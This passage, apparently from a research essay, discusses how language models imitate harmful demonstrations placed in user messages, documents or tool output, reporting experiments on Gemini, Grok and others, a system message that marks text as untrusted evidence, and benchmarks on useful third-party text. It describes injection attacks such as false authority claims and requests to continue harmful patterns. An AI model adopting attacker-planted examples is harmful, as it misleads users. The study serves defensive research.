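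The AI judge also missed many bad answers in this experiment. A human reviewer read a sample of 11 Gemini answers that followed a request and found all of them misaligned, while the judge had flagged only two. The reviewer also read a sample of five Grok answers that followed tool output and found none of them misaligned.

Grok may be more willing to reject harmful examples when they come from a tool, rather than ignoring tool output in general. In one published example, it said that it had to decline to continue the pattern and then gave a reasonable answer about criminal justice. It could not have declined the pattern if it had ignored the tool's output. Rejecting only harmful examples would be a more useful kind of separation than ignoring all tool output. To find out which Grok does, researchers would have to check whether it continues a useful pattern from the same source.

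GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers with either demonstrations or documents. They may resist the harmful content in both forms, so this result doesn't show that they treat the two differently. The test also had only 32 answers per condition, so a true rate of around 10% could still have produced no misaligned answers. Kimi K2.5 showed a weak effect for false beliefs (6.2% against 0%) and almost none for finance.

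Several open-weight Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent advantage for demonstrations, even with 128 examples. Most refused or became incoherent. The clear positive results therefore come mainly from closed models, which their developers can change without changing the name. Liu and colleagues saved the outputs, but other researchers may be unable to test the same versions.

*Conditional misalignment* reports that some remedies for emergent misalignment after fine-tuning appear to work, but the bad behaviour returns when a test includes cues from the training data. Likewise, a model that gives no misaligned answers with one prompt format might give some with another, which is another reason for caution about the zeros.

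### Marking the text as evidence

A developer can use the system message to tell a model how to treat a passage. Liu and colleagues tested this on Gemini with user messages that contained harmful answers and an attempt to make the model continue them. Some attempts asked directly, and others falsely claimed special authority. The researchers kept each user message identical and only added or removed a system message that marked the passage as untrusted evidence.

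Without the system message, between 13% and 56% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the subject, the attack and whether tags surrounded the passage. With the message, none of the 105 answers in each of the eight comparisons was misaligned, though the true rate in each could still be as high as about 3.5%.

A model could achieve this by ignoring the passage, so the researchers checked whether Gemini could still use it as information. They hid a verification code in the untrusted text and asked Gemini for it, while an attack tried to make the model give a wrong one. With the system message, Gemini reported the correct code 64 times out of 64 in every condition. Without the message, one attack reduced this to 15 out of 64, so marking the text as evidence made the model better at using it.

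But finding a code is an extractive task, so the check doesn't show whether Gemini could still learn a labelling scheme from examples in the untrusted passage, or from genuine demonstrations elsewhere in the same prompt. The researchers also did not test adaptive attacks.

How well the method works may depend heavily on the model. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and varied each instruction's position, role and written label separately. When the first instruction was in the system message, all the Qwen models followed the later one in most conflicts. When the task was to choose a tool or a place to write a file, every model tested followed an instruction less often if it was in the real system message than if the same words were in a user message with a label naming their source. Laddha and colleagues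 studied instructions, not demonstrations, but their results suggest that a system message like the one that protected Gemini could be much less effective in other models.

### Text to learn from and text to imitate

Gemini could use a passage as a source of facts without adopting the behaviour in it, and this required no new training or change to its components. This is the fourth kind of separation described at the start, controlling which text the model treats as an example. It separates text used for facts from text to imitate, rather than harmful text from useful text, so good examples presented as documents would presumably also have less influence on how Gemini behaves.

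The result is therefore a limited answer to Millière's fourth premise. A developer who knows which parts of a prompt are documents can block their harmful influence and let the model learn from demonstrations elsewhere in the prompt, as long as those demonstrations still work. This doesn't help when an attacker can write the demonstrations.

It is also unclear what happens inside the model. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream of gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, that corresponded to harmful content combined with a request to continue it. They found one that could still distinguish such prompts when tested on new financial examples and on sports. But subtracting it while the model ran reduced misaligned answers only from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, and subtracting random directions gave rates between 6% and 22%. Adding the direction they found didn't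 increase misaligned answers.

The direction therefore accompanies the behaviour, but there is no good evidence that the direction causes it. Liu and colleagues did not test individual attention heads, so no evidence yet links the effect of presentation to the heads that copy falsehoods or to function-vector heads.

### Useful examples from a source the model discounts

Suppose a user attaches a spreadsheet of 20 correctly labelled customer complaints and asks a model to label 500 more. The examples arrive as a document. If the model has learned not to imitate documents, it may read the spreadsheet accurately and still label the new complaints in its own way.

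Losing examples like these could substantially reduce a model's performance. *Meta-Tool* (2026) tested small models on tasks that use software tools. Adding five examples to the documentation raised average success from 25.5% to 47.0%. Models that already had the examples gained only 5 points from the documentation.

Even moving useful demonstrations between trusted parts of a prompt can change their effect. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved an identical block of five demonstrations around the system and user messages of ten open models. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, 49% of news summaries improved when the block was at the start of the system message, but only 1% did when it was at the end of the user message. The best position varied, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did far better on school mathematics problems with the demonstrations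 at the end. Cobbina and Zhou did not test examples in documents or tool output.

Developers' published rules let models use some of the helpful text from these sources. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tool output, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority by default, but a user can delegate authority to them explicitly or implicitly. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally wants it to follow the instructions in the project's README file. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) similarly asks Claude to treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information, and to decide what to do based on guidance from the people it is working for.

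Both rules are mainly about instructions. A demonstration can influence a model without instructing it to do anything, so the rules don't clearly settle when a model should imitate a pattern it finds in a file.

Security tests may not show whether discounting such text makes a model less useful. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier agent benchmarks for containing no helpful third-party instructions. A model that ignored all third-party text could look very secure on such a benchmark without being penalised. Their own benchmark has 60 tasks that include helpful third-party instructions, along with 560 attacks.

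A similar test for demonstrations would use examples to teach a model invented labels or a cipher. The examples would appear in a user message, a document or a tool's output, and the test would measure how much they improve accuracy in each. It would then present harmful examples in the same three places. If moving the examples out of the user message reduced the benefit of the useful ones as much as the imitation of the harmful ones, the model would only be giving less weight to the source.

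The user with the spreadsheet can probably get around the problem by asking the model to follow the examples in the file. But the same kind of request raised Gemini's misaligned answers from 0% to 68% when the documents were harmful. If an attacker has altered the file, the user's request restores the influence that the attacker's examples lost by being presented as a document. The model would then have to judge the examples by their content, which fine-tuning can teach it to do for some kinds of harm.
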